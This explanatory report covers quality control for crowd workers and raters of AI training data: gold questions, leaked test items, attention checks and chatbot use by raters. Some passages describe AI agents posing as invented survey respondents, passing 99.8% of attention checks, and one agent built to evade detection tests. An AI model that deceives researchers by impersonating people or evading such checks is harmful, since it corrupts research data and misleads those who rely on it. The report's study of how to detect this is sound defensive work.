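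They found no cheap remedy. Collecting more answers per ordinary question seemed to help little for its cost. Always showing the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference. Programmatic gold would help only if the variants looked different enough from one another. Their earlier paper, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), had already concluded that the most common countermeasures don't work in practical settings.

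A developer could also compare answers across workers, since people who do well on gold questions but guess on ordinary ones will disagree with their colleagues on the ordinary ones. A group could defeat this comparison by agreeing on its answers, but if the developer also checks accuracy on gold questions, the group has to pass both checks.

### What workers did with marked questions

Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones, which ignored every unmarked question. In an experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, Checco and colleagues asked people to decide whether reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group worked as usual, another saw every gold question marked, and the last had a faulty tool that missed a third of the gold questions and gave an uncertain result for another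 third.

Workers with perfect marking spent more time on the marked questions but about the same time in total. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for the group without marks. After the first three pages, when they seemed to be testing the tool, they got 92% of the unmarked questions right, compared with 64% in the other group. The faulty tool made no measurable difference to time or accuracy.

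Checco and colleagues suggest that people worked better because they worried less about hidden monitoring. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Workers in a pilot got about 90% of the ordinary questions right, so the group without marks may have been unusually weak. Participants also used the tool for only a few pages and knew that the client had supplied it. People who install such a tool themselves to save time might behave more like the simulated workers.

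The researchers conclude more broadly that clients and platforms should base quality control on trust instead of surveillance. They argue that gold questions let a few answers decide whether someone keeps earning, and cite research linking electronic monitoring to lower trust in management. They would instead encourage longer working relationships, shared procedures for settling disputes, workers' reviews of clients, and work records that workers can take between platforms. Keeping workers longer also protects the gold set, since fewer newcomers have to take the opening quiz.

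Their experiment, like Hettiachchi and colleagues' experiment with visible gold, supports being open about testing but not ending it. The platform still scored the gold questions and told workers when they got one wrong, so the experiment compared open testing with hidden testing and had no untested group. Checco and colleagues also acknowledge that their tool could hurt workers who have spent years building a good record under the present system.

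### The GRE in 1994

Educational testers have dealt with leaked items for much longer. ETS used to give the GRE, an exam for admission to US graduate schools, only on paper, a few times a year, with different questions each time. In 1993 it introduced a computer version, which ran almost every day and reused questions from a pool.

In 1994 Kaplan, a test preparation company, sent 20 employees to take the computer version of the GRE once each and told them to remember what they could. Together they recalled 70–80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS suspended the computer exam for the last week of December to tighten security. Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) reported that ETS had no evidence that students had cheated this way.

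Kaplan had a commercial interest in the result, because computer testing made its classes more expensive to run. But Nancy Cole, the president of ETS, later admitted under oath that one or two good memorisers "could have given a substantial advantage to a subsequent test-taker". *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, a group critical of ETS, quotes this from court documents. According to those documents, ETS's own test developers had warned of the danger a year before the launch, and ETS then used a single pool of questions for more than ten months.

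The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reported that ETS responded with more pools and hundreds of extra questions. A commentary in Education Week (1995) said "thousands upon thousands" of questions were needed, compared with fewer than 500 a year for new paper versions. Even so, some questions later appeared on websites in Asia. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reported that ETS then spent four years and $12 million on a revised exam, but dropped the exam because ETS could not provide enough places at test centres.

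### Larger pools and retired items

A developer with one fixed qualification test is more exposed than ETS was, because every applicant sees every item. The usual remedy is to draw each person's test from a larger pool and limit how many people see any one item. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* describes a widely used method that caps the share of test takers who see an item, for example at 20%.

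The next table shows what this would achieve for a 30-item test if 20 applicants pooled their memories. It assumes that the developer uses all the items equally often and that each applicant remembers half of what they saw.

| Share of applicants who see each item | Items needed | Share of the pool the group could collect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | Nearly all |
| 20% | 150 | 88% |
| 5% | 600 | 40% |
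| 1% | 3,000 | 10% |

A limit of 20% therefore stops a friend from passing on most of a test, but does little against an organized group. A developer can switch between several pools so that a stolen list goes out of date, but must then keep writing new items. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) note in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* that rotating pools and exposure limits greatly increase the number of items test makers must write.

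Monitoring can show which items to replace. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes a method for finding when an item's results change because people know it in advance. Suppose 60% of applicants normally get an item right. If a fifth of them learn the answer beforehand, the figure rises to 68%. Sampling error alone could produce that rise among 50 applicants, but is unlikely to among 300. A developer who retires an item on this evidence loses one item and doesn't have to accuse anyone.

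### Unusual answers and response times

Identifying the people who saw leaked items is harder. Psychometricians use person-fit statistics, which measure how unlikely a person's pattern of right and wrong answers is under a model of the test. A common one first adds up

L = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the model's probability that someone of this person's ability gets the item right. The analyst then subtracts the expected value of L and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means that the pattern is surprising.

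Suppose two raters each answer 6 out of 10 items correctly. Someone of their ability has a 0.9 probability of getting each of five easy items right and a 0.3 probability for each of five hard ones. The first rater gets all the easy items and one hard one right, which gives a result of 0.9. The second gets only two easy items but four hard ones right, which gives −4.4. The second rater may have memorised some of the hard answers, but a housing lawyer who got hard questions about tenancy right and easy ones about slang wrong could produce the same pattern.

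The statistic also needs a correction, because the analyst estimates ability from the same answers that the statistic is used to check. Researchers still debate how best to correct it, most recently in *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026). No correction would expose someone who had learned every answer, since a perfect score contains no surprising mistakes.

Comparing people's results on old and new items works better against leaks. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method that caught 80% of people with advance knowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, on a test where 15 of the 28 items had leaked. If 50 of 1,000 applicants had seen the items, this method would flag 40 of them and about 28 of the 950 who hadn't. With that many false flags, it is better to give flagged applicants a fresh test than to dismiss them.

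Response times add evidence, since someone who already knows an answer may give it unusually fast. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) combines response times with answers, but urges caution because its model attributes every unexplained deviation to advance knowledge. Kaskov and colleagues used a cruder rule, blocking workers for 14 days if they labelled an image in less than a second. This rule easily catches the fastest clickers. A longer minimum time would also catch skilled people who work quickly, and careless workers could still avoid detection by waiting.

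None of these statistics will reveal a rented account if the person using it does good work. Identity checks can reveal one, but a check at registration only establishes who opened the account. To find out who is using it, a company has to repeat the check during the work, a practice closer to the monitoring at issue in the complaints against Outlier. A developer might reasonably reserve repeated checks for work that requires a licence or degree or involves confidential material.

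### When rehearsal is real learning

People also improve when they retake a test, even if nothing has leaked. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of ability tests covering 134,436 people. Scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations on a retest, enough to move someone from the middle of the original group to about the 60th percentile. The gains were larger when people had coaching or took the identical test again. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002), which studied 4,726 applicants for law enforcement jobs, found that gains can continue past the second attempt.

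Sommer and Arendasy give typical gains for different kinds of preparation:

| Preparation | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Getting used to the format | Negligible |
| Taking a different version of the test | 0.22–0.23 |
| Taking the identical test again | 0.37–0.42 |
| Practising on sample items | 0.22–0.40 |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33–0.64 |

Changing only the surface of a test item gives little protection. If a developer replaces the names and dates but keeps the same reasoning, people who have seen the original gain almost as much as they would from repeating the identical item.

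When people retake an ability test, their gains reflect better ways of solving that particular kind of problem and don't seem to extend to broader ability. A rater's test is often meant to measure something narrower, such as whether the person can apply the guide, and practice may teach that skill. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes of a higher second score: people have become more able, something irrelevant such as unfamiliarity no longer holds them back, or they have learned tricks that work only on the test. In the first two cases, the second score is a fairer measure than the original one.

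*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) reports that, among people who took a knowledge test twice, the second score predicted later academic performance more accurately than the first. But people who passed on their first attempt did better afterwards than people who reached the same score on their second, so a pass on a retake is still slightly weaker evidence than a first-time pass.

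Workers can also learn from what they share with each other. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghostcrafting AI*, interviewed 34 platform workers in Bangladesh, many of whom had built their skills through training centres, online videos and chat groups. One belonged to a group formed during a course, whose members helped each other fix errors they couldn't solve alone. A company that banned all discussion of its tasks would stop this kind of help as well as the trade in answers.

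Practice on test items is useful only if the knowledge transfers to new ones. A rater who has learned how to find the correct notice period can judge a reply about a different tenancy, but one who has only memorised that item 14 is "incorrect" can't. A developer can check which has happened by giving a retake with half old items and half new ones of similar difficulty. If a rater who first scored 60% now gets 85% on both halves, the practice has worked. If the rater gets 85% on the old half but 60% on the new one, they have probably remembered the answers, though with only 20 items in each half a gap that large can also arise by chance.

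## Do attention checks remove careless answers or the wrong people?

Attention checks test only whether a rater is reading, whereas gold items test whether the rater can do the work. Researchers often discard everything from people who fail an attention check. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) report that 42% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2019 excluded people this way. But the checks sometimes flag careful people and miss careless ones.

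### Six ways to look for carelessness

The best-known attention check comes from *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009). It looks like an ordinary question with a list of sports to choose from, but an instruction in the long paragraph above it tells people to click the title instead. Only those who read the paragraph know to do this.

A more direct check tells the rater which answer to give. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) gives the survey item "Please mark strongly agree for this question" as an example. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of AI-generated dialogues about violence against women and girls, raters had to find a quoted line in the dialogue and tick the box beside it.

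An absurd statement is one that no attentive person could agree with. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) quote the question "While watching television, have you ever had a fatal heart attack?" in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*.

Researchers can also look for carelessness in ordinary answers and response times.

| Method | Whom it catches | Where it goes wrong |
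|---|---|---|
| Instructional manipulation check | People who skip long instructions | Fails careful people who think they already know what the question is |
| Instructed answer | People who click without reading | Passes people who look out for checks and skim the rest |
| Absurd statement | People who agree with everything | Fails people who take "fatal" to mean "serious", or who are joking |
| Repeated items | People who contradict themselves | Passes people who always give the same answer, unless one version is reversed |
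| Runs of identical answers | People who choose the same score every time | Passes random clickers, and flags careful raters whose items all deserve the same score |
| Minimum time | People who answer faster than anyone could read | Passes people who leave the page open, and flags fast readers |

Screening methods often pick out different people. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), nine participants failed the attention checks, but the recruitment platform Prolific flagged only one of them as too fast. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), the researchers read the answers of a participant flagged for finishing quickly, found them coherent and kept them.

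Passing an attention check doesn't show that a rater is competent either. One candidate for Hakimi and colleagues' project on TikTok comments passed the attention checks but barely agreed with the others about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13). A rater who reads every word of a reply about tenancy law but doesn't know the notice period would pass all six kinds of check.

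### The case for excluding people who fail

Careless answers add noise, which can hide a real difference. Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 213 people at New York University to imagine a hot day at the beach and state the most they would pay for a soda. The soda came from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store, depending on the version of the question. Earlier research had found that people will pay more at the resort, but someone who skims can miss the few words that differ. The attention check came after the question, and 46% failed it.

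| | Resort | Grocery store | Variance of the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | $3.04 | $2.05 | 3.5 |
| Failed the check | $2.43 | $3.05 | 26.4 |

The researchers found no effect of the wording in the full sample, but a clear one among people who passed, whose prices varied less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 220 people per version with the variance of the full sample, but about 55 with the variance among those who passed. Even after allowing for the 46% who fail, excluding them would more than halve the number of people to recruit.

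However, a few absurd prices can produce a very large variance, and a researcher could remove those prices without an attention check. The difference in how the two groups responded to the wording was also small enough to be due to chance.

Oppenheimer and colleagues then tested whether people who fail the check are simply less sensitive to such wording. In a second experiment, 144 people took the check first and could not continue until they passed. Fifty failed at first, and 35 of them passed on their second try. Afterwards, the people who had initially failed were willing to pay $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else. The most likely explanation for the first result is that people who failed had not been reading.

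Lundmark and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in 66 data collections with 194,433 people, about 40% of whom failed attention checks. The average effect was 0.05 with everyone included, 0.06 among those who passed and 0.02 among those who failed. Excluding those who failed left the number of statistically significant effects at 57 of 66, with two gained and two lost. If answers vary about as much among those who pass as among those who fail, losing 40% of the sample roughly cancels the benefit of the larger effect.

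The type of check also mattered. People who could say which version of the experiment they had seen showed clearly larger effects than those who could not. The difference between people who passed and people who failed was smaller for checks that told them outright which answer to choose, and there was no difference for subtle traps like the one from 2009. Different studies used different checks, so other features of the studies may explain part of this.

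### Who fails, and how consistently

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances reported in 2014 that failure rates on attention checks varied with education, age and ethnicity. Excluding people who fail can therefore change who is in the sample. Suppose half of a developer's raters are graduates, and 90% of graduates and 70% of the others pass any one check. After one check, graduates make up 56% of the remaining raters. If everyone must pass three checks, and results are independent within each group, the share rises to 68%.

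Failure rates don't show why one group fails more often than another. If its members read less carefully, the developer loses mostly poor answers. If they struggle with the check's long, awkward instructions, the developer loses careful raters. Excluding more people from one group also changes the makeup of the sample. This matters little when raters are checking a fact such as a notice period, provided the remaining raters are accurate. It matters much more when the developer wants to know which jokes people find offensive or which replies they prefer.

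Berinsky and colleagues also found that a single check is an unreliable measure of a person's attention. They put four checks in a survey, each instructing people to choose particular answers. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reports that 69% of people passed the check about websites and 81% passed the one about favourite colours, but the correlation between the two results was only 0.41. Those figures imply that more than half of the people who failed the website check passed the colour check.

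Using several checks helps only if the exclusion rule allows for an occasional slip. Take 1,000 raters, of whom 800 are attentive and pass each check 95% of the time, while 200 are inattentive and pass 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, three rules give these results:

| Rule | Attentive raters excluded (of 800) | Inattentive raters excluded (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| One check, exclude anyone who fails | 40 | 140 |
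| Three checks, exclude after one failure | 114 | 195 |
| Three checks, exclude after two failures | 6 | 157 |

The last rule is better than a single check on both counts. In *ConVAWG*, raters could be excluded only if they failed more than two checks. Hakimi and colleagues were stricter, requiring 80% accuracy on attention checks. One candidate who had three checks in the qualification test was excluded after failing one.

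### How checks affect later answers

An attention check can make people more careful on the questions that follow. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz (2015) gave people a check either before or after questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. People did better on such questions when the check came first.

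The effect may not extend to ordinary questions. In the 2016 study by Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, crowd workers took a check before or after survey questions whose answers are known to shift with details such as the order of the options. Taking the check first made no difference to those shifts, and the samples were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a modest change.

Developers usually welcome any extra care from raters, but it becomes a problem when they want to know how a chatbot comes across to ordinary users, who don't start by looking for traps.

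People who do many online studies also learn the common checks. More than 90% of Mechanical Turk workers routinely pass them, according to Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues. Practice may not be the only reason, since Hauser and Schwarz reported in 2016 that these workers also did better than college students on checks that were new to them. Their future work depends on clients' approval, which gives them a reason to read closely. But a check that nearly everyone passes screens out few people, and some AI systems pass attention checks too.

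### Excluding people partway through an experiment

Excluding people can produce a false difference between experimental groups. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against dropping people based on anything the experiment could have affected.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 100 raters to score short replies and 100 to score long ones. Half of each group are patient and give an average score of 4, while the other half are hurried and give an average of 3, whatever the length. At the end, all the patient raters pass an attention check. Among the hurried raters, 80% pass after short replies but only 20% after long ones, because the long replies tired them.

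| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, everyone | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Average score, only those who passed | 3.56 | 3.83 |

The long replies now look better only because more of the hurried raters have been removed. This kind of bias can occur even when failure rates are equal, since different sorts of people could fail in each group. Giving the check before assigning people to a version avoids the problem. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on how TikTok affects Americans' views of China, does this. One of its checks appears to be about films but contains an instruction to select "Romance" and "Science Fiction".

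### When three quarters of the raters fail

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, recruited 124 crowd workers to find errors in short hotel advertisements written by a language model. Each worker compared ten advertisements with the longer descriptions they came from, highlighted any wrong passage and labelled it as incorrect, misleading or "non-checkable", meaning the description didn't mention it.

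Two of the ten were attention checks that the researchers meant to be easy. One paired a description of a hotel in Dubai with an advertisement promising views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed the checks.

The researchers had taken many of the usual precautions. They had hired native English speakers with approval rates above 90% and run three pilots. They paid everyone £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for those who passed the checks.

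There is good evidence that the work was poor. Experts reviewed 60 of the highlighted passages and found no error in 32 of them. When two groups of workers marked the same advertisements, only 28–38% of one group's highlights overlapped with the other's. The checks therefore correctly flagged the batch.

It is less clear that the checks identified the careless workers. The paper doesn't explain what counted as a pass. If workers had to choose the right label, a careful person could have failed. The description didn't mention the Hudson views, so that person could have marked them "non-checkable", but the guide classed a wrong place name as "incorrect". Requiring workers to pass both checks also lowers the pass rate. If each check had the same pass rate and the results were independent, 24% passing both would mean about half passed each one.

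An earlier round of the same research suggests that the task was part of the cause. Workers in that round only had to say whether an advertisement contained an error and what kind, and about two thirds passed the single check, which contained an obvious invention. Highlighting exact passages was harder, and the problem was worse with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a claim in the description marked it as an error, despite advice to use the browser's search function.

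The workers' carelessness and the difficulty of the task probably both contributed to the failures. A worker who gives up searching a long text is being careless, but when three quarters fail despite a bonus, replacing them with similar people is unlikely to help much. The paper doesn't compare the expert-reviewed errors of workers who passed with those of workers who failed, which would be the most useful evidence. Excluding the workers who failed would also have left about 240 of the 992 ratings, or one for every two advertisements. The researchers kept the flawed data to test automatic judges, and concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments.

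### Exclude, report or prevent

Researchers who favour exclusion can point to the noise in the 2009 experiment. They can also cite Kung and colleagues (2018), who note that instructed answers have succeeded in screening out careless people. Exclusion is easiest to defend when researchers set the rule in advance, give the checks before the experiment and allow one mistake. Leaving someone's answers out of an analysis is also milder than refusing to pay them.

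Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several checks and reporting results at different levels of attentiveness, so readers can see whether a finding depends on who is excluded. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports its main results under three exclusion rules, with samples of 156 to 165 people. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* kept eight people who failed a check because they had written substantive answers elsewhere. It also included the check result as a variable when analysing the questionnaire that contained the check. In *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) propose giving everyone a practice passage with factual questions before the experiment, to measure attention on a task similar to the real one.

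Nakamura and Imai go further and correct for errors in the checks. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible patterns of results, which are just enough to estimate the share of attentive people and how often attentive and inattentive people pass each check. Like the Dawid and Skene model of raters, the method assumes that the checks' errors are independent. It also assumes that the experiment has no average effect on inattentive people.

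They applied it to an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues in which 376 people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. An article stressing public safety reduced support for allowing the rally, compared with one stressing free speech. The drop was 36 percentage points among everyone, 40 among those who passed all four checks and 48 after the correction, though the margins of error overlap. In a second experiment, on spotting false news, only 66% of people got all three comprehension questions right on the first attempt, but the method estimated that 84% had taken in the advice, so requiring three right answers would have excluded many people who had understood.

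These corrections apply to averages over many people, so they can't fix an individual rating that someone gave without reading. A developer who needs every label to be right gains more from preventing carelessness. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues cite research showing that people take more shortcuts when surveys are long or questions are difficult. The hotel task could have been shorter and easier if each worker had checked a single claim against one paragraph.

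Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend giving the check early and making people retry it until they pass, which keeps everyone in the study. They also found that supervision helps. Among students with no particular interest in psychology, 29% failed when they worked alone, compared with 14% of a similar group with a supervisor in the room.

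## Do the checks still work when raters can ask an AI?

A rater who knows nothing about tenancy law can paste a test question into a chatbot and copy out the correct notice period. The developer sees a right answer but can't tell whether the rater worked it out. Gold items, attention checks and entry exams all depend on raters working out their own answers, which developers can safely assume only when someone is watching the raters.

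### What a correct answer still tells a developer

Suppose 100 people apply to check replies about tenancy law, and 40 of them know the subject. A test that passes 90% of those who know it and 10% of those who don't will pass 36 people who know it and 6 who don't, so 86% of those who pass are competent. If 20 of the 60 who don't know the law ask an AI, and 90% of those 20 pass, then 58 people pass in total and only 62% of them are competent. If all 60 ask an AI and pass at the same rate, 90 people pass and 40% of them are competent. That is the same share as among the applicants, so the test doesn't help the developer select competent people.

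*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in online studies. People whose typing records suggested outside help scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so an employer who hired the top scorers would have favoured people who seemed to have had help.

Comparing raters with one another has a related weakness, because raters who ask the same chatbot share its mistakes. Suppose three raters judge each item, and each independently asks the chatbot with probability a. At least two of the three will pass on the chatbot's answer on this share of items:

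3a²(1 − a) + a³

If three raters label each item and each independently asks an AI 1% of the time, at least two of them will ask on about 3 items in 10,000. That share rises to 26% of items if they each ask a third of the time, and to 93% if they ask 84% of the time. Researchers have published estimates close to all three rates, so the damage depends heavily on which one applies.

When the items are chatbot replies, the AI a rater consults may also resemble the one being tested. If the consulted AI gets a notice period wrong, it is likely to approve a reply with the same mistake, and training on that approval would reinforce the mistake.

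Raters may consult an AI now and then or have it do the whole job, and the difference matters. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, calls the first partial mediation and the second full delegation. People who delegate fully use AI agents, which are programs that can open web pages and fill in forms without help.

Ordinary checks still catch some people who consult an AI rather than have it do the whole task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave online workers a survey about drones with a multiple-choice question testing whether they had understood a paragraph. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the other workers. The researchers suggest that some people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. The chatbots the researchers tested answered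 the question correctly, so an agent completing the whole survey would probably have passed the check.

### From the first estimate to an artificial respondent

Veselovsky and colleagues published the first estimate in 2023. According to Xu and Malkin, the team used typing records and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. This task was especially likely to attract AI use because summarising is tedious and a chatbot can do it easily. Veselovsky and colleagues later reduced AI use, but did not end it, by blocking copying and pasting and showing the questions as images.

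Full delegation became a serious concern in November 2025. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person, with a consistent background and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so passing one no longer shows that a person read the question.

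Westwood's experiment shows what is possible, but it does not measure how many survey respondents are agents. Westwood acknowledged that researchers had no precise measure of the problem.

### How often people use AI

Several studies have since tried to supply one. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined workers' chatbot histories in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Studies by Xu and Malkin and by Asher and colleagues looked at how people typed and pasted. Two other teams looked for AI agents. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) did so in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*.

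| Researchers | Evidence | Share with signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | ChatGPT histories matched to 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers | 1% of submissions |
| Xu and Malkin | Pasting and admissions in a five-minute survey, about 50 people per platform | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Asher and colleagues | Typing records of 928 people on Prolific | About 9% |
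| Gordon and colleagues | An automatic test for agents, given to 5,200 people from 10 platforms | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five tests for agents, given to 893 people on seven platforms | From 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk |

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They contacted people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to another study, asked for their Prolific records as well, and looked for ChatGPT messages sent while a Prolific task was open. They used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer, and its labels matched a human reader's on 88 of 100 submissions.

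About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but they averaged 1,747 submissions each, and a single use in three years was enough to count. Only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the sample, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each.

Clients approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. In 60 cases where the instructions had plainly prohibited AI and the client had decided whether to pay, the client paid every time.

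The 1% figure leaves out other chatbots, which three quarters of these workers used more than once a month. Even if ChatGPT provided only a third of all the AI help, the total would be no more than about 3%. Selection bias is a bigger worry, because only 27% of those eligible for the earlier study completed it and donated their chat histories, and someone who regularly submitted AI answers had a good reason to refuse.

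Gordon and colleagues found few agents outside Mechanical Turk. Even there, the suspicious answers looked more like they came from scripted bots than from language models. Differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents or AI help.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded that study, two of its authors work for the company, and a third used to advise it. Prolific also owns the detection tool. In a trial, the tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objected that outsiders can't test it. The trial is good evidence that the tool recognises common agents, but it can't show how the tool would do against an agent built to evade it.

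Zhang and colleagues tested 211 people in person, and their tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of them. The tests flagged 6% on Prolific, a difference that could be due to chance. They can also flag people who look up or paste answers, so the online figures don't count only agents.

They also invited independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the tests. One designer who knew the tests built an agent that they never caught, but the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That cost deters cheating on cheap surveys, but it would be a much weaker deterrent on an AI training task that pays $50.

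### The dispute over Westwood's warning

Critics accepted that Westwood's agent worked but disputed the size of the threat. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complained that the debate had treated three different things as one: people who ask an AI for help, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that run their own accounts on a recruitment platform. Westwood had demonstrated the second. An agent of the third kind would also need a believable account history and have to pass the platform's checks on devices and behaviour across many studies.

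They also objected that Westwood had withheld the agent's code. In February 2026, a follow-up by Westwood and Frederick checked typing speed and pasting to look for AI use on one platform. Rothschild and colleagues said the follow-up did not disclose its questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, and did not appear to have used known ways to discourage AI. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply in May, and they posted it themselves. Of the five, Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it.

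The distinction between the three cases is sound regardless of who makes it. The claim that platforms would catch agents with their own accounts is harder to assess, because the platforms hold much of the evidence.

Researchers can easily mistake odd behaviour for automation, as a parallel exchange shows. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) warned in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* that bots might have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because some response times followed unusual patterns. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times don't imply bots. The original team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its evidence had been insufficient, but it still saw a danger.

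### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 1% and 84% comes from differences between the platforms. Mechanical Turk had serious quality problems before chatbots existed, and 41% of Xu and Malkin's participants there had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated groups. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026, so a developer starting now can't recruit there.

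The task matters too. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, presumably including many where a chatbot would be little use. Xu and Malkin, and Asher and colleagues, looked at particular studies in which people had to write answers.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. The 8% in Xu and Malkin's survey was four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. They found one suspected user among 50 people who took a longer version, and none among 50 whom they had asked not to use AI.

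Asking people directly gives different numbers again. In an earlier survey of about 800 Prolific users, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about any use of AI, not just on open-ended questions. Of the 504 they asked directly, only 11% said they had ever used it to help with a study. An indirect method that hid individual answers gave an estimate of 14% for the other 1,996. Yet about 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT every week. If they behaved like the weekly users whose histories the researchers saw, at least 43% of all the workers surveyed had used it on a study. The two groups of weekly users were not identical, but many people had probably forgotten a single use or preferred not to mention it.

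### People who train AI for a living

None of these studies measured raters who work for AI developers, and those raters may use AI more or less often than people taking a five-minute survey. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help on tasks that took longer and paid better, and AI training tasks often do both. Many also require written critiques, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. But a contractor with steady work has more to lose than a survey taker whom clients almost always pay.

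Cox found that contractors on OpenAI projects do lose their jobs for using AI. One said it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts don't show what share of the ratings came from AI.

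One dismissed contractor said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. That sounds more like a lack of motivation than of skill, so a harder entry exam might not have helped.

An internal document told reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools are unreliable. Instead, they were to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers also could not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their comments.

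The document also told reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because doing so would make AI use easier to hide. A wrongly accused contractor therefore doesn't know what to rebut. Someone who naturally writes formal, tidy prose could lose their job this way, and Cox's report gives no figure for how often reviewers are wrong.

A ban on AI also does nothing about other bad work. The contractor who told Cox about answering at random, or deliberately choosing the worst reply, made those choices without an AI. Ordinary gold items could expose both habits, but a reviewer looking for AI-style writing would have no reason to be suspicious.

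### Can anyone recognise AI-written text?

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 relied on their own impressions, and 28 mentioned an AI-like style. Only five used automatic detectors. Researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond, and some of the other 56 may have missed AI use. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey.

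Detectors have trouble with short answers, paraphrased text and text that a person and an AI wrote together. Even a fairly good one would accuse many innocent people where AI use is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones:

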